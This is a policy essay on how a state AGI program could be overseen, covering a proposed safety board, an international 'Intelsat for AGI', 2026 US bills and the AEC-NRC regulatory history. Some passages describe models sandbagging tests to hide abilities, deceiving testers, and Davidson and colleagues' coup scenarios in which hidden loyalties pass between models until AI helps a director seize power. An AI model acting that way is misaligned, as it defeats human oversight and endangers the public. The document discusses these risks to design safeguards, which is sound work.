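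The verification project would look for ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. A forbidden computation leaves no physical trace in a data center for inspectors to measure, as they can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. The team, perhaps working at the Energy Department's Sandia laboratory, would therefore work on controls built into the chips. The project could operate outside the secret core of the program, which would make it easier for other countries to take part.

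Lastly, the board would have to approve a plan for using AI to do AI research. The plan would limit the AI systems' authority and cap how much they could speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse reckons that if they made research 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it.

### A board that can say no

Most of these features would be part of the project, so their staff would work for the organization they were checking. Safety accountability depends mainly on the board.

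Hastings-Woodhouse considers two precedents. One is the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on atomic energy during the last months of the war. She likes that civilians led it, since AGI, like atomic energy, would have many uses outside the military. But the committee could only advise, and its scientists had even less influence, since the four physicists on its advisory panel weren't members of the committee. She thinks the government created the panel partly to appease scientists who were worried about using the bomb, many of whom disagreed with the panel's conclusions anyway.

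She prefers the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that reviews safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The law requires them to be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of suitable people. These experts serve on the board itself, whereas the Interim Committee's scientists sat on a separate advisory panel.

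The Energy Department must let the safety board into its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her AGI board the power to make binding decisions, as the NRC does. Congress would authorize it by law to approve or refuse the training of a large model at each new level of computing power, and the use of a trained model for particular kinds of research. The board would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as the contractors working on site. If the supermajority needed for approval were two-thirds, two members of a five-person board could stop the project at a checkpoint.

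Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety and would not let it decide what the AGI is for, because she does not want five people running foreign policy. She admits that the line between safety and policy is blurred, and that fear of a rival could affect how much risk the members accept. A more serious problem is that she also counts the board as part of the "project leadership". It would receive the project's internal reports and approve its research plans, and members who had approved each stage of a program might find it awkward to declare the result unsafe. The NRC, by contrast, has binding power over reactors without running the company that builds them.

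### An international project

Other governments could also act as the check. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out how in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he describes his proposal as almost certainly wrong in its details. His model is Intelsat, through which governments jointly built a global communications satellite network from the 1960s.

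The founders of his "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. They would contract one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would agree not to train models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations outside the project without its permission. China could join later. Countries that stayed out but kept to the limit would receive a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

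A board of governors would run the project, with a seat for every country that held more than 1% of the investment. Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would have 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies among them would have no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include choosing the company, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and setting limits on the values it learns, such as a ban on loyalty to a single country or person.

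MacAskill's draft treaty omits the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. If companies bought the entire 23% and their non-voting shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, just over two-thirds, and could make those decisions alone. He probably did not intend this, since he puts the American share of the votes at 52%, but a real treaty would have to rule it out.

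The physical safeguards are stronger. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could reassemble them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it builds AGI. An ally with a working kill switch could also stop a dangerous model without waiting for an American court or committee.

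MacAskill expects this project to be more legitimate than an American one and less likely to lead to dictatorship, with perhaps a larger lead and so more time to pause. It would also be more bureaucratic and harder to keep secure. Member governments would profit in proportion to their investment, so they would have a financial stake in their votes on whether to deploy a model. He does not dwell on this weakness in the project's safety oversight. His list of major decisions also leaves out starting a larger training run, although members would need a two-thirds majority to adopt the safety policy that governs development.

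### The American proposals of 2026

Members of Congress proposed several separate overseers in 2026 with companies in mind. It is doubtful whether any of these bodies would have authority over a program the government ran itself.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called on 10 September for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". Khanna (2026) would require developers to prove before releasing a model that they could contain it. Models would need kill switches and could not rewrite themselves without human permission. Releasing a model without a certificate would be a crime, and engineers who reported dangers would have legal protection. On 29 September he announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Common Dreams' *Citing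 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) described the ban as temporary and part of a wider plan to regulate the industry.

Neither of Khanna's models has much authority over government programs. The NRC does not license the Energy Department's weapons plants, and the Federal Aviation Administration does not certify military aircraft. An agency closely based on them would not cover a state AGI program unless Congress expressly included it. A certificate required only for release would also miss any model the government kept secret. The NRC is also less independent than it was. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, presidential orders in 2025 gave the White House budget office oversight of the NRC's rule-making and shortened its licensing deadlines.

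A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until the department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor models at every stage, with scientific advice from an independent board.

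The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would cover AGI too. If the ban applied to the government, a state AGI program would be illegal, and there would be no program to oversee.

The ban may not apply to a state program. It covers any "person or entity", but American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, and the reach of "entity" depends on how the bill defines it. The penalties suggest that the sponsors had companies in mind. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and organizations a "corporate death penalty", which would make little sense for a government agency. The ban would more easily cover a contractor building AGI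 for the government. But the president can normally fire the head of a cabinet department, who would therefore struggle to stop a program the president wanted. The bill is also unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

The ATOMIC Act is bipartisan and much narrower. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced it in July. Under the bill, Energy Department laboratories would test the most advanced models for nuclear dangers, such as helping someone build a bomb or behaving deceptively around nuclear facilities. Deseret News (2026) reported that the bill's list of "AI nuclear incidents" includes a model generating Restricted Data.

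The testers would report to Congress within a year and then annually for the rest of the seven-year program, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They would not license anything. An aide to Maloy told Deseret News that the testing was research and "not putting guardrails" on AI.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026) would apply to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. That would probably include any large company working for a state program, but it is unclear whether it would include an agency that did the work itself. The bill gives the testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile, so if the department built the AGI, it would be testing its own product.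 The U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* restricts that agency's own AI work to nuclear security but leaves room for an "enduring" national security AI program elsewhere in the department. The builder and the tester could then be separate offices under the same energy secretary.

At least one bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), another bipartisan proposal, excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" in its definitions. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration has considered an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It would resemble the body that polices American stockbrokers, an odd model for supervising a secret government laboratory.

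### Experts and access

An overseer with the right legal powers could still become a formality. If it had no experts of its own and could not examine the models directly, it would have to rely on the builders' account of them, and its approval would do little more than make the program look respectable.

AI makes this problem worse because nobody has settled how to test for the most serious dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements that do not exist, including tests for loss of control. A government center would develop the tests later, together with the companies it was measuring. A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly to hide its abilities. A state program could hire many of the people best able to notice this, leaving few for the board. General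 AI expertise is not enough, either. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

Her reply is partly practical. Congress can write access into the law, as it did for the nuclear safety board, and the AGI board could recruit from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, or from the people who test new weapons for the Pentagon. These measures would help, but they would not produce the missing tests.

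A better answer is to put the burden of proof on the builders. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, they would have to show that a model was safe, and the work would stop if nobody knew how to do that. Board members would still need enough expertise to recognize a bad argument, but they would not need to know more about the model than its builders do. She accepts that this would delay AGI until the science improved. The president and Congress would have to accept the delay too, possibly for years, while intelligence agencies warned that China was catching up.

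## The case against a single state program

Some critics object that a single state program would have no rival, even if a board had real power to stop it. They doubt that any charter could make such a program safe enough, or they think another arrangement would work better. Some also distrust the historical model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The critics range from researchers who fear dictatorship to free-market writers who fear bureaucracy, so a charter that satisfied one might not address another's concerns.

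### Who could check the only AGI

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if all Western AGI development moved into one project. That project would have more resources than any company has now. Centralizing would remove the competitors that have the skill to spot misconduct and a motive to expose it. With no rivals to take its customers, the project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have to manage with weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government than several companies could be, partly because they would have to share one president's attention.

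*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) extends the argument about concentrated power to the seizure of power. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI that replaced those people would remove this check if it obeyed one person. Military robots might be openly trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. The head of an AI project could also have its AI systems plant a hidden loyalty in the next model, which would plant it in the one after that, until a model with that loyalty was running the army's weapons. Even without robots in the army, a few leaders might keep the AI that was best at strategy, persuasion and hacking for themselves.

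A single project would make all this harder to catch. No outsider would know enough to audit its models, and an audit by the project itself might rely on AI that someone had already corrupted. The armed forces would have one supplier, so they could not use a second company's systems to watch the first's. Outsiders could quickly fall behind what the project knows. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates.

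Davidson and colleagues imagine a government program in 2030, Project Prometheus, whose director replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him and eventually sends robots to surround the White House. This scenario poses a problem for designing a commission. Protecting the director from removal would make it harder for a president to misuse the project, but it would also keep a director in office if nobody could prove his misconduct.

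The argument relies on AI far more capable than the models of early 2025. The deception that researchers had trained into models by then was basic and easy to discover. A more immediate reply is that company executives are no safer. Davidson and colleagues largely agree. They consider leaders inside AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties, and they see a serious risk even with several equally capable companies. Rising costs might leave only one company anyway.

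The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes the same reply from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to "oligarchs". The subtitle of his follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), proposes giving them "$20 and bus fare". Ackerman also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. Nationalization could complete that process by giving the models to people who already command an army. With several companies and a government that regulates them, more people can refuse. The critics have the better case on this point as long as there are several companies.

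A charter could still limit the project to basic training and safety testing, as Forethought suggests, while private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. The charter could also forbid the project to lobby or invest in media companies. Davidson and colleagues would add oversight by legislative committees, courts and ideally allied nations, and suggest that the legislature might have to approve top appointments and dismissals.

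But all of these are policies, which a powerful project could reverse or ignore. Competing companies share their products because they need customers to survive. Forethought asks what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks "once it has huge amounts of power". Written rules are a poor safeguard. Physical control from outside, like the allied kill switches in MacAskill's plan, is better if it is in place before the project becomes powerful. Even so, no charter can create an independent rival with equal expertise. The nearest substitute would be to give the auditors their own laboratory and a copy of every model.

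Forethought describes its work as rough and concludes only that centralization is "probably net bad". Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a greater danger of dictatorship for even a modest reduction in racing.

### Provoking a rival

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It forecasts that great powers will use force to stop a rival from building superintelligence alone, according to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

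If China saw the United States getting close to superintelligence, it might think waiting was dangerous. The Americans might be able to dominate China if they succeeded, and if they lost control of the system, China might suffer along with everyone else. Sabotage would be fairly easy, because training depends on huge data centers and their power supply. China could begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, move on to missiles. The United States could reason the same way about a Chinese project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers. On this view, a state that declared a national program to reach superintelligence first would be announcing what its rivals felt they had to prevent.

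Secrecy would probably not help. A large project's energy use and the movements of well-known researchers would reveal it, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, and even the Manhattan Project leaked in wartime.

A rival might also respond by racing. Forethought thinks an American merger could prompt China to merge its own developers, which might leave the American lead no larger than before. It thinks China could also respond by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to slow the Americans down. But pooling the West's chips might lengthen the American lead and so leave more time for safety work. Forethought does not claim to know which effect would be larger.

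The argument is weaker than it first appears as an objection to state ownership in particular. Chinese planners looking at a giant data center in Texas would care much more about what it could do than about who owned it. The government has also already made some provocative statements without a state program. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* tells visitors that America is in a race and adds, "We intend to win it."

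Private laboratories are also exposed to spying and sabotage, which Harris and Harris use as an argument for a hardened government site. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, and a crisis could turn into a war much faster. The paper also doubts that deterrence could permanently stop progress in AI. Deterrence might still slow both countries down, which people who want more time for safety research would count as a success.

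A charter could reduce the provocation by limiting the project's aims, admitting foreign inspectors and promising other countries a share of the benefits. But it could not make Beijing believe the promises, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check what a data center is computing. Leaving the work to companies would not solve that problem either.

### Innovation and the correction of mistakes

Adam Thierer makes the economic case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 8 June 2026 by R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington. He objects to both full nationalization and milder forms, such as Senator Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of each large AI company.

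Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work. In a market, many firms try different ones, and the bad ideas lose money. Once the government owns the industry, officials choose which firms and methods to support, and companies work to please them. Established firms then gain protection from newcomers, and mistakes last longer. He cites a recent example from the steel industry, where the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

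His main historical source is the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to see the public interest as that of the existing companies. President Jimmy Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the board was beyond reform and helped to abolish it. This is a good argument against having officials run a market, but a weak one against having them judge safety, which the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate for aircraft after Congress abolished the board.

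James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, cites the US Atomic Energy Commission as a warning in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*. He complains that the government put bombs ahead of electricity. It did, but companies could not own reactors until 1954, so nobody can say how much faster they would have developed nuclear power. The designs they later sold mostly grew out of government research, including the Navy's work on submarine reactors.

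State programs can also try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project built plants for three methods of enriching uranium while also making plutonium, and in 1952 the US AEC opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos. A charter could require rival teams and pay one to find faults in another's models. That would answer much of Thierer's argument about innovation, although the teams would still depend on the same funder.

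The best reply to Thierer on safety is that several racing developers may cut more corners than one. Markets correct the faults that customers notice, usually after the harm is done, and customers might be happy with a model that had learned to deceive its testers. Forethought answers that competition can also improve safety, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. It adds that regulation could restrain the worst of the racing, and that teams inside a single project might race each other anyway. Thierer cannot easily use the point about regulation, because he counts "licensing and compliance mandates" among the harms of nationalization and prefers broad taxes and laws that apply to every industry. Yet some form of licensing is what would stop one careless company from setting the pace for the others.

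His worry about free speech is harder for a charter to address. People increasingly get information through AI, and a government that owned the leading models could shape what they learn. R Street cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. A charter could forbid officials to interfere with a model's answers and let private firms sell their own versions. But those firms would still need the government's permission to use the underlying model, which would give officials the kind of leverage Carr had over the broadcasters.

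### Other forms of ownership

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, with shares open to buyers around the world. Foreign governments could invest too, including rivals such as China, perhaps up to 20% for each country. Bostrom calls the idea "very imperfect" and compares it with other arrangements that might realistically happen.

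He thinks established property law would hold up better under strain than an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people a reason to defend the company against seizure, and would offer rival countries a share of the profits and some control. The plan is also close to the present situation, which matters if AGI comes soon. The United States government would promise in laws and treaties not to take over the company, and some of the data centers would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if it broke that promise.

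Bostrom supports his claim of fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national program equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal but still extremely so.

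This comparison works better for profits than for control, because a company's charter can concentrate power as effectively as a government's. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely.

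The plan would improve safety accountability mainly by separating the regulator from the builder. The government could block a product release or halt development until the company met safety standards. But Bostrom would also let the government buy shares, subsidize the company and hold back its competitors, all of which would give the government reasons to be lenient. The safeguards against seizure might also hinder an emergency shutdown, especially at a data center in another country.

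The number of companies matters as much as who owns them. If there is only one, most of the argument about concentrated power applies again, this time to its controlling shareholders and executives. With several, a competitor may sell something harmful that one company refuses to sell. Bostrom recognizes this problem but takes no position on how many companies there should be.

A national program could pay dividends to foreigners under its charter, but it could hardly give them votes and remain national. An international project could give them votes, as MacAskill's proposed project would. Bostrom objects that the most inclusive international projects would take too long to negotiate and that those now in power have little reason to agree to them.

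### Whether a state program is inevitable

All these objections would matter much less if a single state program were coming anyway, since the only useful question would then be how to design it. Aschenbrenner takes roughly that position. Forethought considers three reasons to think such a program is coming anyway and rejects each.

One argument for a single program is that training may become so expensive that only one project can afford it. Forethought replies that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. If training cost each project $100 billion and total revenue were $250 billion, each would take in $125 billion. This assumes that competition wouldn't reduce total revenue. Two competitors would probably cut their prices, so revenue would have to be well above double the training cost. Even so, high costs would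 lead to few projects, not necessarily to only one.

Another concern is that the first project to automate AI research might pull so far ahead that the others no longer mattered. Forethought thinks governments could prevent this by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. A government would have to be willing to impose these rules on its own national champion in the middle of a race with China.

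The last reason is national security, which will certainly get the government involved. But governments depend on steel, jet engines and computers without owning the industries that make them, and contracts or partnerships could give them AI on similar terms. American policy has so far taken this approach. The Genesis Mission brings together 15 federal agencies, companies and universities. Aschenbrenner could still be right, because the years he named are still to come and a serious theft or attack could change policy within weeks.

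## Can one body promote a technology and regulate its safety?

A government that started a state AGI program would have to decide who judges its safety. The US AEC is the fullest test of giving that job to the promoter, because from 1954 until 1975 it both encouraged companies to build reactors and licensed them. The official history, Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), covers the period to 1962. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employed both historians, but they state in their preface that the agency restricted neither their access to documents nor their conclusions.

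### The Fermi reactor dispute

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder turns ordinary uranium into plutonium at least as fast as it uses fuel. The companies planned to cool theirs with liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water. The only comparable American reactor, a small experimental breeder in Idaho, had partly melted two months earlier. During a test, an operator had used the slower of two ways to shut it down, and the accident took two seconds.

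The companies took their plans to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time panel of outside experts that the US AEC had set up to review hazards. On 6 June the committee wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to assure that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The members knew of no proof that the reactor was unsafe, but they wanted experiments to show that the chain reaction would slow down as the core heated up, and that the steel containment would hold if the core melted. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the detailed review, added in a separate letter that new technologies always bring surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail". He thought the best way to find them was to build a prototype first.

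The US AEC's licensing chief, Harold Price, gave the company a copy of the committee's letter in mid-June. The Joint Committee did not get one, despite its legal right to be kept informed. At a House budget hearing on 28 June, members attacked the US AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, for slow progress. Although his agency had not yet decided whether to grant the permit, Strauss replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be there.

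The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the safeguards committee's conclusions at the same hearing to support a request for more research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman of the Joint Committee, about the letter. Anderson later recalled that Murray expected his colleagues to ignore the warning. When Anderson demanded the full text, the commissioners sent it but asked him to keep it "administratively confidential", and Anderson returned it. They refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

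On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a construction permit, with Murray against, and left the split out of their press release. Their staff agreed that nobody could yet say the reactor was safe, but expected to have answers before the company finished building it. If the answers did not come, the US AEC could still refuse an operating license. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that he and his colleagues would not ordinarily issue a permit on those terms, but he feared that waiting "might delay a very important program". Vance was responsible for both the program and the safety finding, so he had a reason to accept a weaker finding than an outsider would.

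### What Congress changed in 1957

Anderson accused the US AEC of "star chamber" proceedings and had his staff study whether to split it in two. Price and the general counsel, William Mitchell, prepared the case for keeping it together, and their case is still a good one. They argued that able engineers would not want to join an agency that only wrote rules, and that regulators needed daily contact with the laboratories and reactor designers. Somebody also had to weigh the new industry's risks against its benefits, and they thought only a body responsible for both could do so properly. Anderson's staff largely agreed, at least until companies were producing nuclear power commercially.

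Anderson settled for three changes. Congress made the safeguards committee a statutory body, required it to review every power reactor and publish its report, and made the US AEC hold a public hearing on each application. The commissioners disliked all three, but Anderson had attached them to a bill they badly wanted, the Price-Anderson Act, which promised up to $500 million of government money for damage from a reactor accident, on top of private insurance. General Electric had told Congress that work on its plant near Chicago would stop without the Act. President Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1957.

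Representative Chet Holifield of California wanted to go further and forbid the US AEC to license any reactor that the safeguards committee opposed. The House overwhelmingly rejected this. From then on, outsiders could learn of a hazard and demand an answer, but the AEC still decided whether to stop a reactor, even though it was also responsible for promoting the technology.

Some reformers now want to loosen the 1957 rules. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends ending mandatory hearings and focusing the safeguards committee on new designs and serious risks. Under that plan, the committee would still review a modern Fermi reactor, but the public might have to ask for a hearing.

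### The courts and the meltdown

Three unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit in August 1956. Their motives were partly political, since they preferred public power to private and an election was coming. The commissioners granted a hearing, borrowed an examiner from another agency to run it, and kept the final decision for themselves. Price wanted the agency's lawyers to defend the permit at the hearing because the commissioners had already approved it. Mitchell thought the lawyers should simply bring out all the evidence. Construction continued throughout, and the commissioners upheld the permit in 1959.

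In June 1960, a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the permit was illegal because, before allowing construction, the US AEC had to find that a reactor could operate safely. The Supreme Court reversed by seven to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), allowing the US AEC to leave the definitive safety finding until it decided on the operating license. Justice William Douglas objected that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". Even Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, told Anderson that the courts had no power to second-guess the US AEC on safety, so it could make mistakes "which no one else can correct".

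The reactor first ran in 1963. On 5 October 1966, while the operators were raising its power, a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and no abnormal amount of radioactivity escaped. The plates, which the designers had added late in the project as a precaution against a meltdown, were the sort of trivial detail Brooks had in mind.

The accident does not prove that the permit was reckless. The operators were running the reactor far below full power, and the safeguards committee had recommended a gradual start-up. But the commissioners had counted on experiments to settle the open questions before the reactor ran. Brooks better understood how much anyone knew when he warned that experiments would miss the questions nobody had thought to ask.

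### The core cooling hearings

The next dispute was about the ordinary water-cooled reactors that companies were selling by the dozen. A reactor core stays dangerously hot after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive products of fission keep releasing heat. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, an emergency system would have to flood the core again within a minute or so. In small reactors, engineers had relied on the containment building to hold a molten core. According to the NRC's chronology, officials first discussed in July 1966 whether a much larger reactor's core could break through the building, and in 1967 a task force advised making emergency cooling the main safeguard.

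The US AEC had barely tested emergency cooling systems. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) takes the critics' side but quotes extensively from the testimony. In late 1970, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor, and the escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The model was too crude to show what a full-size reactor would do, but the computer programs the US AEC used to judge full-size reactors had predicted a different result for the test.

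In June 1971 the US AEC's commissioners adopted interim safety criteria that every reactor already running or awaiting a license could meet. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had found in experiments that fuel rods swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the criteria's maximum. Swollen rods could block the water meant to cool them. The AEC cancelled funding for those experiments the same month.

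The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the criteria in local licensing hearings. Its leading investigators were Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties. The US AEC opened a national hearing in January 1972 to avoid fighting the same case over every reactor. The agency released many internal memos after the challengers threatened to sue, and other documents reached them in unmarked envelopes.

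The memos and the cross-examination revealed how many of the US AEC's own experts disagreed with it:

- Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that analyzed how reactor systems performed, had told the task force before it finished that nobody understood emergency cooling well enough to license reactors on that basis. His deputy, Robert Colmar, called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason" and wanted reactors to run at reduced power.
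- Norman Lauben, a member of the task force itself, said he could not support its official testimony. Reducing one variable by 20%, which others considered within the uncertainty of measurement, could turn an acceptable cooling system into one that failed. The task force's chairman disagreed, but conceded that Lauben knew more about that question.
- P. L. Rittenhouse, the metallurgist whose fuel-rod work the US AEC had stopped, read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts.

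Just before the hearing began, Rosen lost his post and was given an advisory one, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the contractor in Idaho, testified that headquarters had made his laboratory cut almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Milton Shaw, the official in charge of reactor development, accepted "censoring" as a description of what his office did. Haire later lost his job too, though officials denied that this was a reprisal. A government lawyer accidentally handed Ford a sheet of hints for witnesses, one of which was "Never disagree with established policy."

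The US AEC's chairman, James Schlesinger, behaved better than the hint sheet would suggest. He asked the director of Oak Ridge to tell his staff to give their views "fully and without reservation". But he also defended Shaw when a senator proposed taking safety research away from him.

The deeper problem was that Shaw ran both the new breeder program, which he cared about most, and safety research on the reactors companies were already building. The journalist Robert Gillette found that from 1965 to 1968 the US AEC diverted or left unspent $12 million of its safety research money, 8.5% of what Congress had provided. An agency that promotes a technology and controls both its licensing and its safety research can avoid awkward findings by not funding the experiments that might produce them.

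In autumn 1972, before the hearing ended, the US AEC told its local boards to disregard the cooling question and go ahead with licensing 17 plants. The final rules of December 1973 were slightly stricter than the interim ones. Larger tests that began in Idaho in 1978 showed that emergency cooling worked better than the critics had feared, and in 1988 the NRC allowed companies to use less cautious calculations. The dissenters were probably too pessimistic about the reactors, but they were right that the US AEC lacked the evidence it claimed. The agency's own experts were heard only with the help of a young economist and a physicist from outside.

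### The 1974 split

The US AEC had tried to separate promotion from regulation without breaking up the agency. In 1961 it had the regulatory staff report to the commissioners instead of the general manager, and two years later it moved them to offices in another town. In May 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, removed safety research from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned within weeks. But the same five commissioners still made the final decisions on both promotion and safety.

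Energy policy brought in the votes needed to split the US AEC. President Richard Nixon proposed a single energy research agency in June 1973, and the Arab oil embargo that autumn made the idea urgent. The AEC's laboratories were the obvious core of such an agency, but reactor licensing did not belong in one that would also work on coal and solar power. People who wanted more nuclear power and people who distrusted it could therefore support the same bill. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. On 19 January 1975, the NRC took over licensing, and a new research agency, later part of the Energy Department, took over the AEC's other work (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

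The NRC (2014) has since credited the separation with making oversight of the industry credible, but the agency's early record was weaker. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours and, according to the NRC's timeline, nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. Four years later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated found that traces of the old promotional attitude remained in the NRC, which had inherited its staff from the US AEC, even though Congress had removed the conflict of interest.

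The Act also let the agency that ran the government's weapons reactors and laboratories regulate them itself, so copying the Act exactly would leave a state AGI program with no outside regulator.

### India's regulator

India set up its Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in 1983. The board reported to a commission whose chairman also ran the Department of Atomic Energy, the parent of the company that operates the country's power reactors, so it answered to the head of the organization it regulated. It was also funded through the department and relied on the department's experts. A. Gopalakrishnan, who chaired the board from 1993 to 1996, later wrote that about 95% of its review committee members were on the department's payroll.

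In 2000 the department removed the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, its main research and weapons laboratory, from the board's control, and the centre's own safety council took over. The department didn't need a vote in Parliament because the board's powers rested on an executive order.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government for Parliament, examined the board in 2012. The findings included these:

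- The 1983 order had told the board to draw up a national radiation safety policy, and it had never done so.
- Of 57,443 medical X-ray facilities in the country, 52,173, or 91%, were operating without registration.
- The board had missed 85% of the inspections that its own standards called for at industrial radiography and radiotherapy units.
- The maximum fine for breaking the rules was 500 rupees, then about $9.
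- No nuclear power plant had a plan for decommissioning, even after 30 years of operation.

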